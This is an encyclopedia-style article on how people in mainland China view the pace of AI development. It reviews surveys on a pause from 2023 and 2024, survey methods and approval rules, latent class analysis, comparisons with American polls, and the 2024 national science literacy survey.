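# Chinese public opinion on speeding up or restraining AI development

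## The three positions and how opinion is surveyed in China

Public opinion in mainland China on the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) development ranges from wanting the technology built as fast as possible to wanting the whole field to slow down. This is a separate question from whether people like AI, since a student can enjoy a chatbot and still want its makers to take more time. Few surveys in China ask about speed directly, so researchers have to infer much of this opinion from questions about hope, trust, worry and daily use.

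Views on the pace of AI development fall roughly into three positions. Supporters of the fast-development position think companies and the state should develop AI as quickly as possible, or at least that nobody should hold it back. An example is a factory owner who wants better robots next year and thinks safety reviews help foreign competitors. Supporters of the low-risk position want AI to go ahead in uses where errors do little harm, with limits or delay elsewhere. They might welcome automatic translation and parcel-sorting machines but want driverless taxis to wait until they have a longer track record. Supporters of the slowdown position want AI development as a whole to go more slowly or pause. They might include an illustrator who has lost commissions to image generators, or an engineer who fears that people will lose control of very capable systems.

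The same person may favour speed for one use of AI and restriction for another. A woman whose father has cancer may want hospitals to adopt AI that reads scans as soon as it works, and also want a strict limit on the face-recognition gate at her housing compound. To answer a survey with a single question about AI in general, she would have to average the two views. People also disagree about what counts as "low-risk". According to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), the state planning agency will give priority to AI in mining, work at height and disaster response. An error in a mine can kill, but mining is dangerous for human workers too, so two people who both hold the low-risk position could disagree about whether mines should be among the first places to use AI.

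### Pace questions and proxy questions

A pace question is a survey question about how fast AI should be developed, such as "Should China develop AI faster, at the present speed, or more slowly?" A proxy question is about optimism, trust, worry or use, and the researcher infers the person's view on pace from the answer.

That reading can be wrong in several ways. An optimist may expect AI to improve life precisely because she expects the government to restrain it. Someone who trusts the authorities to manage AI may be content with whatever speed they choose. An office worker may use AI every day because his manager insists. And a worker who worries about losing his job to AI may still not want to slow it down, because he may fear even more what happens to his employer if competitors abroad get ahead in AI.

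In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) distinguish what people think about a technology from how they feel about it and what they do about it. They note that supporting a use of AI does not show an intention to use it. They also warn that AI "is not just one thing", because some surveys cover a particular system, others a whole domain such as medicine, and others AI in the abstract. In the 189 opinion studies they examined, 88% of questions dealt with knowledge, beliefs and evaluations, 7% with behaviour and 4% with emotion. Their evidence comes mostly from the United States and Britain, and they urge caution in applying the findings elsewhere, so their distinctions can be applied to China more safely than their percentages.

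In one of their examples, a British survey found that 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% judged the two equal. Reporting only the first two figures would show pessimists outnumbering optimists two to one but hide the largest group. Reporting only the shares wanting AI "faster" and "slower" would mislead in the same way, by leaving out the people who think the present speed is about right.

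### What the government wants, and what experts dispute

Chinese respondents answer such questions in a country whose government has promoted AI for almost a decade. This began in 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The plan aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, up from a target of 150 billion for 2020. The planners also wanted development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", but left most of the laws and ethical rules for later.

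The balance between growth and control has moved back and forth since then. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that China's leaders loosen control when they feel technologically behind and tighten it when they feel strong. They describe light regulation until early 2020, then a crackdown on technology companies and new rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the leadership turned back towards growth. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed that developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which was effectively impossible. Scholars and companies objected, and the final rules of July 2023 were softer. Much of this control concerns what citizens can read and see, which is separate from the slowdown position. A respondent who approves of strict AI rules may be thinking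 of censorship, fraud or privacy and have no view about speed.

The current programme is "AI Plus", a campaign to put AI to use across the economy and public services. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) set a target of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, while also requiring "security and controllability". The document uses "accelerate" for scientific discovery and farming, but says AI-assisted diagnosis should advance "in an orderly fashion" and AI in government offices in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion". These are stock phrases in Chinese official prose, so they are limited evidence, but they resemble a mixture of the fast-development and low-risk positions more than a plain call for speed. This complicates the problem of self-censorship, in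 which people give an answer they think is safe or approved instead of their real opinion. A slowdown is plainly not the approved answer, but either of the other two positions might be.

People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) reports that the national plan for 2026–2030 calls for full implementation of the "AI Plus" programme. People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026) counts 18 provinces with detailed "AI Plus" arrangements in their own five-year plans. By December 2026, according to Xinhua, the planning agency put AI penetration in key industries above 80% and promised stronger regulation over the same five years.

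Chinese experts are split over AI despite the official line. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes a group of advisers who see AI as a new engine of growth. One example is Ji Mo, an economist at DBS Bank, who argues that it can partly offset the ageing of the population. The paper also describes a growing number of sceptics, who object for largely different reasons. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warns that provinces which all build the same AI projects will end up with overcapacity and bad debts. Mei Hong, a computer scientist, thinks that enthusiasts generalise from isolated successes. Cai Fang, a labour economist, does not see the benefits of technical progress trickling down to employment. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, speaks of "existential risks" from large language models. Xi Jinping also asked in July 2025 whether every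 province really ought to be developing AI, computing power and electric cars.

Few of these objections are arguments for slowing AI development. Tan objects to duplication, and ending it might well speed up development. Yao comes closest to supporting a slowdown, but Fu cites him in support of safety guardrails rather than a pause. Fu also calls scepticism about large language models the prevailing view among experts, based on a survey from March 2023. That survey is poor evidence of what experts think now because, as Fu concedes in a note, its data predate China's first AI chatbot. Some individuals are hard to place. Fu includes Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, among the sceptics for calling the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". But in October 2026 Zhu was hosting a programme for People's Daily Online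 about how AI is transforming the economy with unprecedented speed.

### How surveys reach people

Experts can publish their opinions, but finding out what everyone else thinks requires asking them, and the survey method determines whom the results describe.

Household interviews are the most expensive method. Researchers typically sample counties, then neighbourhoods or villages, then addresses, and finally pick one adult at each address. The National Bureau of Statistics sends interviewers door to door for its own population surveys, including the rounds announced in *Fixed-sample follow-up surveys on population will be conducted in June and November* (2026). Interviewers can reach old people and villagers who never fill in web forms, although some respondents may be more guarded when speaking to a stranger. A cheaper method is to text people a link to a questionnaire. This can reach almost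 anyone with a mobile phone, but most people ignore such messages, and those who answer may be unusually interested in the topic. The cheapest method is the online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys and who are usually more urban and educated than the population as a whole.

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being chosen. Well-run household surveys use probability samples. Text-message surveys can come close if researchers draw the numbers at random, but online panels can't because people choose to join them. Probability samples are rare in research on AI opinion generally. Of the 112 studies for which Dreksler and colleagues had information on sampling, only 18% used one, while 43% recruited people online without trying to match them to the population.

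Researchers usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on age, sex, region and similar traits. Suppose graduates make up a fifth of the adult population but half of a panel. The researcher then counts each graduate as 0.4 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.6. If 70% of the graduates and 50% of the non-graduates want faster development, the raw result is 60% and the weighted result is 54%. But a farmer who has joined an online panel is probably not much like a farmer who has never heard of one, and giving his answers more weight doesn't correct for that difference.

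Even a perfect probability sample differs from the population by chance, and the margin of error indicates how large that difference is likely to be. If a share p of a simple random sample of n people give a particular answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 respondents and an even split, this is about 3 percentage points either way; with 10,000, it is about 1 point. The formula covers only chance error, not the effects of leading questions, people who refuse to answer or people who hide their views, and a panel of 100,000 volunteers can have a tiny nominal margin and still be far from the truth.

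### Official approval

China's Statistics Law, last amended in September 2024 according to NPC Observer's *Statistics Law of the People’s Republic of China*, also requires people and organisations outside the mainland to get approval for surveys inside it. Under Article 52 of the State Council's *Regulations for the Implementation of the Statistics Law* (2017), a foreign body must hire a Chinese institution licensed for foreign-related surveys, and a social survey also needs approval as a project. The National Bureau of Statistics decides on social surveys that cover more than one province, and the provincial statistics office decides on the others. An illegal survey can bring a fine of up to 2 million yuan even if it earns no money.

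The National Bureau of Statistics (国家统计局) sets out the procedure in its 2004 measures on foreign-related surveys (*涉外调查管理办法*). They cover surveys that foreigners commission, fund or help to run, and Chinese surveys whose results go to a foreign organisation. Market research, on how goods and commercial services sell, must be done by a licensed firm but doesn't need project approval. Any other collection of information about society by questionnaire, interview or observation is a social survey, which does need approval. A foreign company could therefore ask which chatbot people pay for without project approval, but a question about whether China should develop AI more slowly would almost certainly count as a social survey. The applicant must submit the questionnaire for approval, and any later change needs fresh approval. The measures forbid, among others, surveys that might undermine social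 stability. The front page of an approved questionnaire must show the approving office, the approval number and a statement that participation is voluntary.

These rules are old but still in use. The Chongqing statistics office cites them as a legal basis in its guidelines on permits and inspections, 重庆市统计局's *重庆市统计行政许可、行政检查裁量权实施规范* (2025), and commits to deciding on social surveys within seven working days. Approval affects survey evidence on the pace of AI development in two ways. Officials see the wording of a foreign-commissioned survey before any respondent does, so researchers may drop awkward questions in advance. Respondents who read the front page also learn that a government office has approved the questions.

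### What counts as a province

Mainland China has 31 provincial-level units, all called "provinces" here: 22 ordinary provinces, five autonomous regions such as Tibet and Xinjiang, and four cities that report directly to the central government (Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing). Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan are not included. The 31 units have equal administrative rank but differ widely in population and wealth. The 2020 census found 126 million people in Guangdong and fewer than 4 million in Tibet, and economic output per person in Beijing is roughly four times that in Gansu.

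For a pollster this is mostly a problem of sample size. A national sample of 10,000 that mirrors the population would include about 890 people from Guangdong, giving a margin of error of about 3 points there. It would include only about 26 people from Tibet, where the margin would be 19 points. If 50% of them favoured faster development, actual support in Tibet could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%.

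## Surveys that ask how fast AI should develop

Nobody appears to have published a survey in which people in mainland China chose between rapid AI development, low-risk uses first, and slower progress across the board, so there are no known national figures for how many people favor each. Such a survey may exist in a consultancy's report or in a Chinese journal with few foreign readers.

Two published surveys come closest to asking how fast AI should develop. In April 2023 and again in April 2024, researchers asked Chinese respondents about a pause of at least six months. The idea came from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published on 29 March 2023. The letter's signatories, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wanted laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

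A pause is more extreme than a slowdown, so opposition to a pause is a poor guide to how fast a person wants AI to develop. Someone who wants AI to develop at half its present speed may still think a complete stop is absurd and answer no. Many people who want AI to start with low-risk uses would probably also answer no, as would nearly everyone who wants it developed as fast as possible.

### The 2023 survey on the open letter

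The first answers from China came within a week. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, reported the views of 566 people who had filled in an anonymous online questionnaire by 4 April. The Center is a Beijing research organisation under Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and it ran the survey with an AI ethics institute at the Academy. The participants came from most provinces, though the Center gives no provincial results. They chose to take part and were far from typical Chinese adults. Only four months after ChatGPT came out, some 92% already knew about "giant AI models" and 85% had at least tried a related product or service.

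The letter proposed a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 27.39% of respondents (155 people) were in favour. Another 5.65% (32) wanted a six-month pause on all research into large models, 30.57% (173) were against a pause, and 29.51% (167) did not believe that one would be effective. The Center does not describe the answers of the remaining 39 respondents.

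Together, the two kinds of supporter make up 33%, against 31% opposed. The gap of 14 people is too small to be meaningful. The sample was not random, but even in a random sample of 566, chance alone could shift the difference by 6 or 7 points either way.

The 167 people who expected no effect may still have wanted a pause, since a person can predict that a pause would fail while wishing that it would succeed. Support for a pause that worked was therefore between 33%, if none of them would have welcomed it, and about 63%, if all of them would have. The answers can't narrow this range because the questionnaire mixed a question about what people want with one about what they expect.

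In written comments, supporters of a pause worried that nobody can explain how large models reach their answers, that people might misuse them or lose control of them, and that they would put people out of work. Some feared that AI might become conscious, enslave humanity or destroy the world. Others objected to the speed itself. One comment begins "Development is too fast" and adds that no effective method of regulation exists yet.

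The Center pooled comments from people who opposed a pause with comments from those who thought it futile. Some thought that the benefits of large models outweigh the drawbacks, or that society could deal with the problems without stopping development. Others called a pause unrealistic, and one dismissed the call for it as "just a show". Still others thought that large models were overrated and that fears about them were therefore meaningless. These doubters were grouped with the enthusiasts, even though a few of them wanted the state to stop tilting its investment towards large models, which would presumably slow that branch of AI down.

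Respondents agreed much more widely on a second question, about whether an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large AI model used in social services. Overall, 90.81% said yes, as did 82.66% of those who opposed a pause. The question did not specify what the framework would contain, who would enforce it or what it would cost, and people find it easy to support safety when those details are left out. It also covered only the use of models and not their training, which was the subject of the open letter, so a developer could accept every such rule and still build larger systems at full speed.

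The Center reports that 45.71% of the people who worked on large models opposed the pause, a higher share than in the sample as a whole but still less than half. More than 24% of them supported the letter's proposal, not far below the overall figure. Elsewhere, the Center says that 45.71% of the pause's opponents worked on large models, but this cannot be right, because no whole number of people out of 173 opponents comes to 45.71%. The first version fits 32 people out of 70, and a group of 70 also fits the Center's statement that 81.43% of these practitioners wanted the mandatory framework (57 out of 70).

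Some of the other professional groups were probably very small. The Center reports that 23.52% of psychologists and cognitive scientists expected large models to have a negative effect on society, which matches 4 people out of 17. It also attributes one opinion about competition between nations to 0.15% of participants, which would be less than one person.

### The 2024 survey of students in Beijing

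A year later, Corvino and Li (*Survey*, *China Brief*, 2024) put a similar question to 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the country's two most selective universities. They recruited about half the students from each university between 18 and 20 April 2024, using the universities' "Treehole" (树洞) message boards, which only current students can enter. They paid each participant between 3 and 20 yuan through WeChat. About 60% of the respondents were men, which the researchers believe is close to the real proportion on the two campuses, although neither university publishes it.

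The survey asked the students whether they would support a worldwide pause of at least six months in work on large-scale AI systems. More students opposed the pause (43.29%) than supported it (35.16%), and about 21% were neutral or uncertain. Support was close to the 33% found the year before, but this may be a coincidence, because the populations were different and the students had no option for saying that a pause would not work. Students who thought so had to answer that they were opposed or neutral, though some may have supported the pause anyway.

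The word "worldwide" probably affected the students' answers, and they were not asked whether China should slow down alone. A student who favours a pause that also binds American companies may strongly oppose one that binds only Chinese companies. Other answers suggest that the students had this distinction in mind, since 60.7% rejected the statement that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 25.68% accepted it.

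About 80% of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 7.49% disagreed. Corvino and Li do not publish a table that combines answers to this question with answers to the one on a pause. But at least 15% of the students must have held both views, because the 80% who were optimistic and the 35% who wanted a pause add up to 115%. So at least two in five of the students who supported a pause also expected AI to do more good than harm.

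The same calculation gives a stronger result for 2023. In that survey, 487 people (86.04%) expected large models to have a positive effect on society. Even if all 79 of the others had supported a pause, 108 of the 187 people who supported one would still have been optimists. Using optimism as a proxy for support for fast development would therefore have misclassified more than half of the people who wanted a pause.

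Of the students, 85.3% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI and 6.03% disagreed. (The article's opening summary misprints the first figure as 31%.) At least 66% of those who opposed a pause must therefore have wanted regulation, a combination also common in 2023. The question did not mention any particular rule, so the answers are weak evidence of how fast the students thought AI should develop.

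Fear of extinction explains at most half of the students' support for a pause. 17.32% worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race and 63.71% did not, while twice as many students supported a pause as had this worry. When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, they put AI that does not share human aims last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

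One candidate is privacy. When the students ranked the risks of AI, including misinformation and bias, 26.64% put surveillance or loss of privacy first, more than chose any other risk. Existential risk received the second-most first places, although AI came last when the students compared it with other possible causes of human extinction, such as nuclear war. These results are compatible because a person can think that AI is the least likely cause of extinction and also that extinction would be the worst thing AI could cause.

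Corvino and Li warn that their results cannot be generalized to China as a whole, because all the respondents were students at two elite universities in Beijing. They also concede that the students may have given safe answers. The survey was anonymous, but students had to provide a WeChat ID to be paid. Self-censorship could have inflated the 85.3% support for government regulation, which is the official position. If it also affected the 35% support for halting AI development, the true figure was probably higher, because a halt goes against national policy and cautious students would have tended to hide their support for it.

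### Pace questions since 2024

The students' answers appear to be the latest from mainland China to a published survey question about how fast AI should develop. No comparable result has come to light for 2025 or 2026, when AI agents spread and the State Council set targets for the "AI Plus" campaign. The 2023 question concerned a next generation of models that hardly anyone had seen. Systems well beyond GPT-4 are now in everyday use, so the same wording would no longer make sense, because it would cover products that many respondents use at work.

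Chinese survey organisations have focused on questions other than how fast AI should develop. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, for instance, surveyed city residents about AI in 2019 and 2023. *Cognition and Empowerment* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) reports how strongly people agreed with statements such as "I am optimistic about AI" and "I worry about AI harms". These statements are only proxies for views on the pace of development, and the two surveys on a pause give reason to interpret them cautiously.

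### Dividing respondents into groups

Even with a good sample, a researcher would still have to decide how to group respondents, and that choice can change the result more than any sampling error does. In the 2023 survey, the share of the 566 respondents in favour of restraint ranges from a small minority to an overwhelming majority, depending on the definition.

| Who counts as favouring restraint | People | Share |
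|---|---|---|
| Those who want a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 155 | 27% |
| Those who want either kind of pause | 187 | 33% |
| Those who want a pause or doubt that it would be effective | 354 | 63% |
| Those who want a mandatory ethics and safety framework | 514 | 91% |

A headline writer could report that a third of these respondents want to restrain AI, or that nine in ten do, without misquoting anything.

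Of the 173 respondents who opposed a pause, 143 wanted the mandatory framework and 30 did not say that they did. Only those 30, about 5% of the sample, gave answers to both questions that fit the fast-development position. The 143, who make up 25%, resemble holders of the low-risk position in wanting development to continue under limits, but they can't be counted as such because they weren't asked whether AI should start with harmless uses. Another 33% supported a pause, and the remaining 36% expected a pause to have no effect or gave an answer that the Center does not describe. The respondents were 566 volunteers surveyed in one week of 2023, so these figures can't be used to estimate how opinion divides across China.

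A forced-choice question, in which each respondent picks one statement from a short list, is the simplest way to get cleaner groups. For the three positions, it might read: "Which comes closest to your view? China should develop AI as fast as possible; AI should go ahead where mistakes do little harm and wait elsewhere; AI development as a whole should slow down; not sure." The shares are easy to read, and anyone can repeat the question a year later, but respondents with mixed views have to choose the closest option.

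The results also depend heavily on how the options are worded. Fox News asked American voters to choose between a careful approach to developing AI, to manage potential risks to the country, and rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten chose rapid advancement. But "careful" sounds favourable, a careful approach need not be slow, and the question had no neutral option. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) describes a more balanced question, which gave a reason for speeding up (better lives and richer economies) and a reason for slowing down (safety), and let people take neither side. In January 2024, 47% leaned towards slowing down, 24% leaned towards speeding up, and 29% took neither side. The two polls also differ in date and in the people they covered, so wording may not explain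 the whole gap.

A second approach is to ask people how much they agree with many statements and sort them into groups afterwards. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) collected answers that could be grouped this way. To capture mixed preferences, it measured support for slowing AI development with three statements instead of a single choice between policies. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two statements were in favour of slowing AI down, through public campaigns or government regulation, and the third was against such regulation. The paper reversed the scores on the third, so that a 2 became a 6, and averaged all three.

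The reversed statement limits the effect of respondents who agree with everything. Someone who answers 7 three times scores 7, 7 and 1, for an average of 5 instead of 7. But an average also hides differences between respondents. Someone who answers 4 to all three statements averages 4, and so does someone who strongly supports public campaigns (7), strongly rejects government regulation (1) and is neutral on the third statement (4).

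Latent class analysis keeps such patterns apart. It is a statistical method that infers groups from the way people's answers go together. The groups are "latent" because no single question reveals them. The researcher assumes that the population consists of a certain number of classes, and that each class has its own probability of agreeing with each statement. Within a class, one answer is supposed to carry no further information about another. If πₖ is the share of the population in class k, the probability of a particular set of answers y₁, y₂ and so on is

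P(y) = Σₖ πₖ × P(y₁ | k) × P(y₂ | k) × …

The computer starts with rough guesses about the size of each class and how its members answer. It uses these to calculate how likely each respondent is to belong to each class, re-estimates the classes from those probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

An invented example shows how the method would place one person. Imagine three statements: that China should develop AI as fast as possible, that AI should wait in uses where mistakes can kill, and that developers should pause work on the most powerful systems. Suppose that the analysis has produced these classes:

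| Class | Share of population | Agree: as fast as possible | Agree: wait where mistakes can kill | Agree: pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-development | 40% | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| Low-risk | 45% | 50% | 90% | 20% |
| Slowdown | 15% | 10% | 90% | 80% |

A woman agrees with the first two statements and rejects the third. Her result for the fast-development class is 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.95, or 0.068. For the low-risk class it is 0.45 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 0.162, and for the slowdown class it is 0.15 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.20, or about 0.003. Dividing each by the total gives a 69% chance that she belongs to the low-risk class, a 29% chance of fast-development and a 1% chance of slowdown. Because she seems to want both speed and caution, the researcher can keep these probabilities instead of assigning her to one group.

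In practice, three statements would not be enough to fit a model with three classes. The model has eleven unknowns, two for the sizes of the classes and nine for their answers, but three yes-or-no answers can form only eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent facts. Five statements give 31 facts for 17 unknowns, and most studies would use more than five statements.

The method divides respondents into classes even if their opinions vary along a continuous scale, and its tidy output can hide this. Statistical tests help to choose between, say, three classes and four, but the researcher names them. A class that agrees with every statement may consist of people with complicated views, or of people who rushed through the survey for the 3 yuan payment. If the survey has no statement about low-risk uses, no low-risk class can emerge. A Chinese study would therefore benefit from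 also asking the forced-choice question and checking whether respondents fall into the same group both ways.

### How the Chinese results compare with American ones

American pollsters regularly ask about the pace of AI development, and they got similar answers in 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, in which 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. YouGov (2026) found 65% and 1% around the end of May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% and 8% from an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults in September.

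| Survey | Respondents | Restraint | In between | Against restraint or for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, April 2023 | 566 online volunteers in China | 33% want a pause | 30% expect no effect | 31% oppose a pause |
| Corvino and Li, April 2024 | 1,028 students in Beijing | 35% want a pause | 21% neutral or uncertain | 43% oppose a pause |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | 63% "too quickly" | 19% "right pace", 16% not sure | 2% "too slowly" |
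| YouGov, May–June 2026 | US adults | 65% "too quickly" | 22% "right pace" | 1% "too slowly" |
| Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | 64% "too quickly" | about 25% "right pace" | 8% "too slowly" |

The American and Chinese surveys asked different questions, so the roughly twofold gap in the restraint column doesn't establish that Americans are twice as keen to slow AI down. The Americans were judging the present speed of AI, while the Chinese respondents were judging a policy. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still reject a six-month pause because it seems crude or unenforceable, or because a rival would ignore it. The last column is even less comparable, since opposing a pause is very different from thinking AI is too slow. The American surveys also came two or three years later and aimed to represent all adults. Pew and AP-NORC both used standing panels recruited by probability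 sampling, while the Chinese researchers used message boards and volunteers.

Small differences in wording may matter even among the American polls. AP-NORC asked about AI "in the U.S.", and 8% found development too slow, compared with 1% and 2% in the other polls. Naming the country may have led some people to think of foreign competition. But the other polls took place months earlier, so opinion may have shifted instead.

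American questions about a pause make a fairer comparison. Corvino and Li list two from 2023. In a YouGov poll, 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause on certain kinds of AI development, depending on the framing, and 19% to 23% opposed it. The research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated 51% in favour and 25% against. Support in both was well above the 33% and 35% in the Chinese surveys. But the American pollsters told respondents that technology leaders had signed the open letter, which probably led some to say yes, and the question put to students in Beijing had no such cue. The American samples also represented a cross-section of adults, while the Chinese ones consisted of elite students and of volunteers who nearly all knew about large models. The gap may well reflect a real difference between the countries, but it could also come from comparing the general public in one with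 highly educated people in the other. Only a survey asking ordinary Chinese adults about a pause would resolve this.

Some Chinese respondents may now hear a question about slowing AI down as a question about giving in to the United States, a complication that hardly existed in 2023. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, an American AI company, called on AI companies to slow AI's progress for the sake of safety. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, cites Chinese experts who see both sides of the resulting American debate as attempts to contain China's AI. Pollsters could test whether this view affects answers by asking half of the sample about a worldwide slowdown and the other half about a slowdown in China alone.

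## National surveys of hope, worry and acceptance

National surveys of Chinese opinion on AI are far larger than the two surveys about a pause, and interviewers for the best ones visited people's homes. Their questions cover hope, worry, trust and use, so they measure views on pace only indirectly. The most detailed is the 2024 civic science literacy survey. The China Association for Science and Technology, the official umbrella body for scientific societies, has used such surveys to test adults' knowledge of science since 1992. It carried out the 2024 round with the National Bureau of Statistics and added questions about AI.

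### The 2024 science literacy survey

The survey combined two samples (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2025, *Current Situation and Characteristics in the Development of Scientific Literacy of Chinese Citizens*). Interviewers visited about 10,000 people aged 18 to 69 at home, using a probability sample designed by statisticians at the Bureau. About 20,000 more people answered online through a link in a text message. The researchers sent these messages to fill quotas for different kinds of people, so the online part is not a probability sample.

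About half of the respondents answered the AI questions. *Chinese Citizens' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses 15,149 valid responses from all 31 provinces, 10,015 of them online and 5,134 in person. The survey team weighted the in-person answers by sex, age, education and residence in town or countryside. It weighted the online answers using propensity scores, estimating how likely each kind of person was to appear in the online sample and counting the less likely kinds more. But two-thirds of the AI answers still come from people who chose to open the link, which weighting can't change.

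| Topic | National result |
|---|---|
| China's development of AI | 46.2% very confident, 37.0% fairly confident |
| Growing use of AI in daily life | 31.6% more hopeful than worried, 48.4% equally hopeful and worried, 9.5% more worried |
| Adopting more AI in work and life | 75.5% in favour |
| AI replacing one's present or intended job | 41.5% expect it, 42.0% neutral |
| Knowledge of AI | 12.5% know it very or fairly well, 46.6% moderately, 13.2% not at all |
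| Use of AI | 20.7% always or often, 35.6% sometimes |

The most quotable result, that 83.2% are confident in China's AI, is probably the least informative about how fast people want AI to develop. The question concerns China's prospects in AI. Someone who wants a slowdown could answer "very confident" because she expects Chinese laboratories to succeed, and that success might be what worries her.

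Some of the other answers are probably too favourable to AI. Most questions asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and every statement about AI's usefulness praised it. One included a reason to agree, calling AI a good thing because it helps with work or housework, and 70.8% agreed. Another said "I can skilfully use AI products to help with my daily work", and 64.2% agreed, although only 56.3% use AI even sometimes. At least 8% of respondents therefore claimed skill with products they rarely or never use. Some may have overstated their skill, and others may have agreed with whatever they read.

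### Mixed feelings and the pace of development

The question on hope and worry comes closer than most proxies to measuring opinion on the pace of AI, because it concerns AI's growing use in daily life rather than AI in the abstract. Nearly half of the respondents were equally hopeful and worried. This fits the low-risk position well, since someone who sees both benefits and dangers has good reason to want AI in some places and not in others. But nobody asked the respondents whether or where they wanted limits.

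People can choose the middle answer for different reasons. A programmer may fear losing her job and still want China to build better models before anyone else does. A father may enjoy the assistant on his phone but want the whole field to slow down before his son starts work. Some people probably choose it because they have no opinion, which would be understandable among the 13.2% who know nothing about AI.

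In the published totals, 48.4% had mixed feelings and 75.5% wanted more AI in work and life, so at least 23.9% gave both answers. Between about half and all of the mixed group therefore wanted wider use of AI. This makes it hard to describe the group as opponents of the technology, but its members could still hold any of the three positions on pace.

People can favor adopting AI and still want its development slowed, so the low rates of outright opposition to adoption (2.2% among graduates and 3.9% among people with primary schooling or less) don't show that few people want a slowdown. The Beijing students who supported a pause but were optimistic about AI, for example, might well agree that people should use it more.

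### Education, occupation, age and residence

Opinion differs most sharply over jobs. People who know less about AI are generally more likely to expect it to replace them.

| Group | Know AI very or fairly well | Expect AI to replace their job |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 12.5% | 41.5% |
| University graduates | 28.0% | 34.1% |
| Primary schooling or less | 7.2% | 47.0% |
| Town residents | 13.0% | 38.1% |
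| Rural residents | 11.8% | 48.7% |
| Farmers | 10.0% | 47.7% |
| Aged 60 to 69 | 8.9% | 56.5% |

Graduates are also more likely to want more AI in their work and lives (82.4%, compared with 70.2% of people with primary schooling or less) and to use it always or often (43.5%, compared with 18.4%). This is probably because graduates who work in offices are more likely to have used AI for tasks such as drafting reports than to have seen it do their whole job.

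Officials and civil servants are the most enthusiastic occupational group, with 46.2% strongly favouring wider adoption and 38.6% rejecting the idea that AI will replace them. They have the strongest reason to endorse a government programme, so their answers may partly reflect their position. Students know the most about AI (36.9% know it very or fairly well), but they are unsure how it will affect their careers, and 51.1% are neutral on whether it will replace the job they want.

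Tang and colleagues describe industrial workers as combining low knowledge, high anxiety and high use, but the evidence for this is limited. Among these workers, 13.4% know AI very or fairly well, slightly more than in the population as a whole, and 44.9% are neutral about replacement, compared with 42.0% nationally. However, 5.1% strongly oppose wider adoption, the highest share in any occupation. This small minority may be the first place to look for supporters of a slowdown.

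Of people aged 18 to 29, 35.9% are more hopeful than worried, the highest share in any age group. Yet only 19.9% of them strongly agree that AI is a good thing, compared with 34.2% of those aged 60 to 69. The older group also has a larger share who are more worried than hopeful (13.1%, compared with 9.5% nationally) and the largest share who expect AI to replace their job. In *精准施策，弥合人工智能素养鸿沟* (Yan and Hu, 2026), two researchers at the institute behind the survey warn of "blind trust" among the elderly. The figures suggest that older people's views are more mixed, with both more enthusiasts and more people who are worried.

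Many people in their sixties have also retired, so the question about replacement was largely hypothetical for them. Tang and colleagues treat the answers as a measure of anxiety, but respondents were only reporting what they expected. A 65-year-old farmer who expects machines to take over his fields may be delighted, especially if his children have moved to the city and nobody else wants the work.

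### Low knowledge, high confidence and high job worry

Rural residents know less about AI than town residents (22.0% know nothing about it, against 8.3%) and are more likely to expect it to take their jobs. But they are also more confident in China's AI development, with 50.8% very confident, compared with 44.0% of town residents.

The question about confidence concerned China, while the question about worry concerned the respondent's own livelihood. The country can benefit from AI even if individual packers or tractor drivers do badly. High confidence may even increase the worry, because AI is more likely to replace workers if the industry succeeds.

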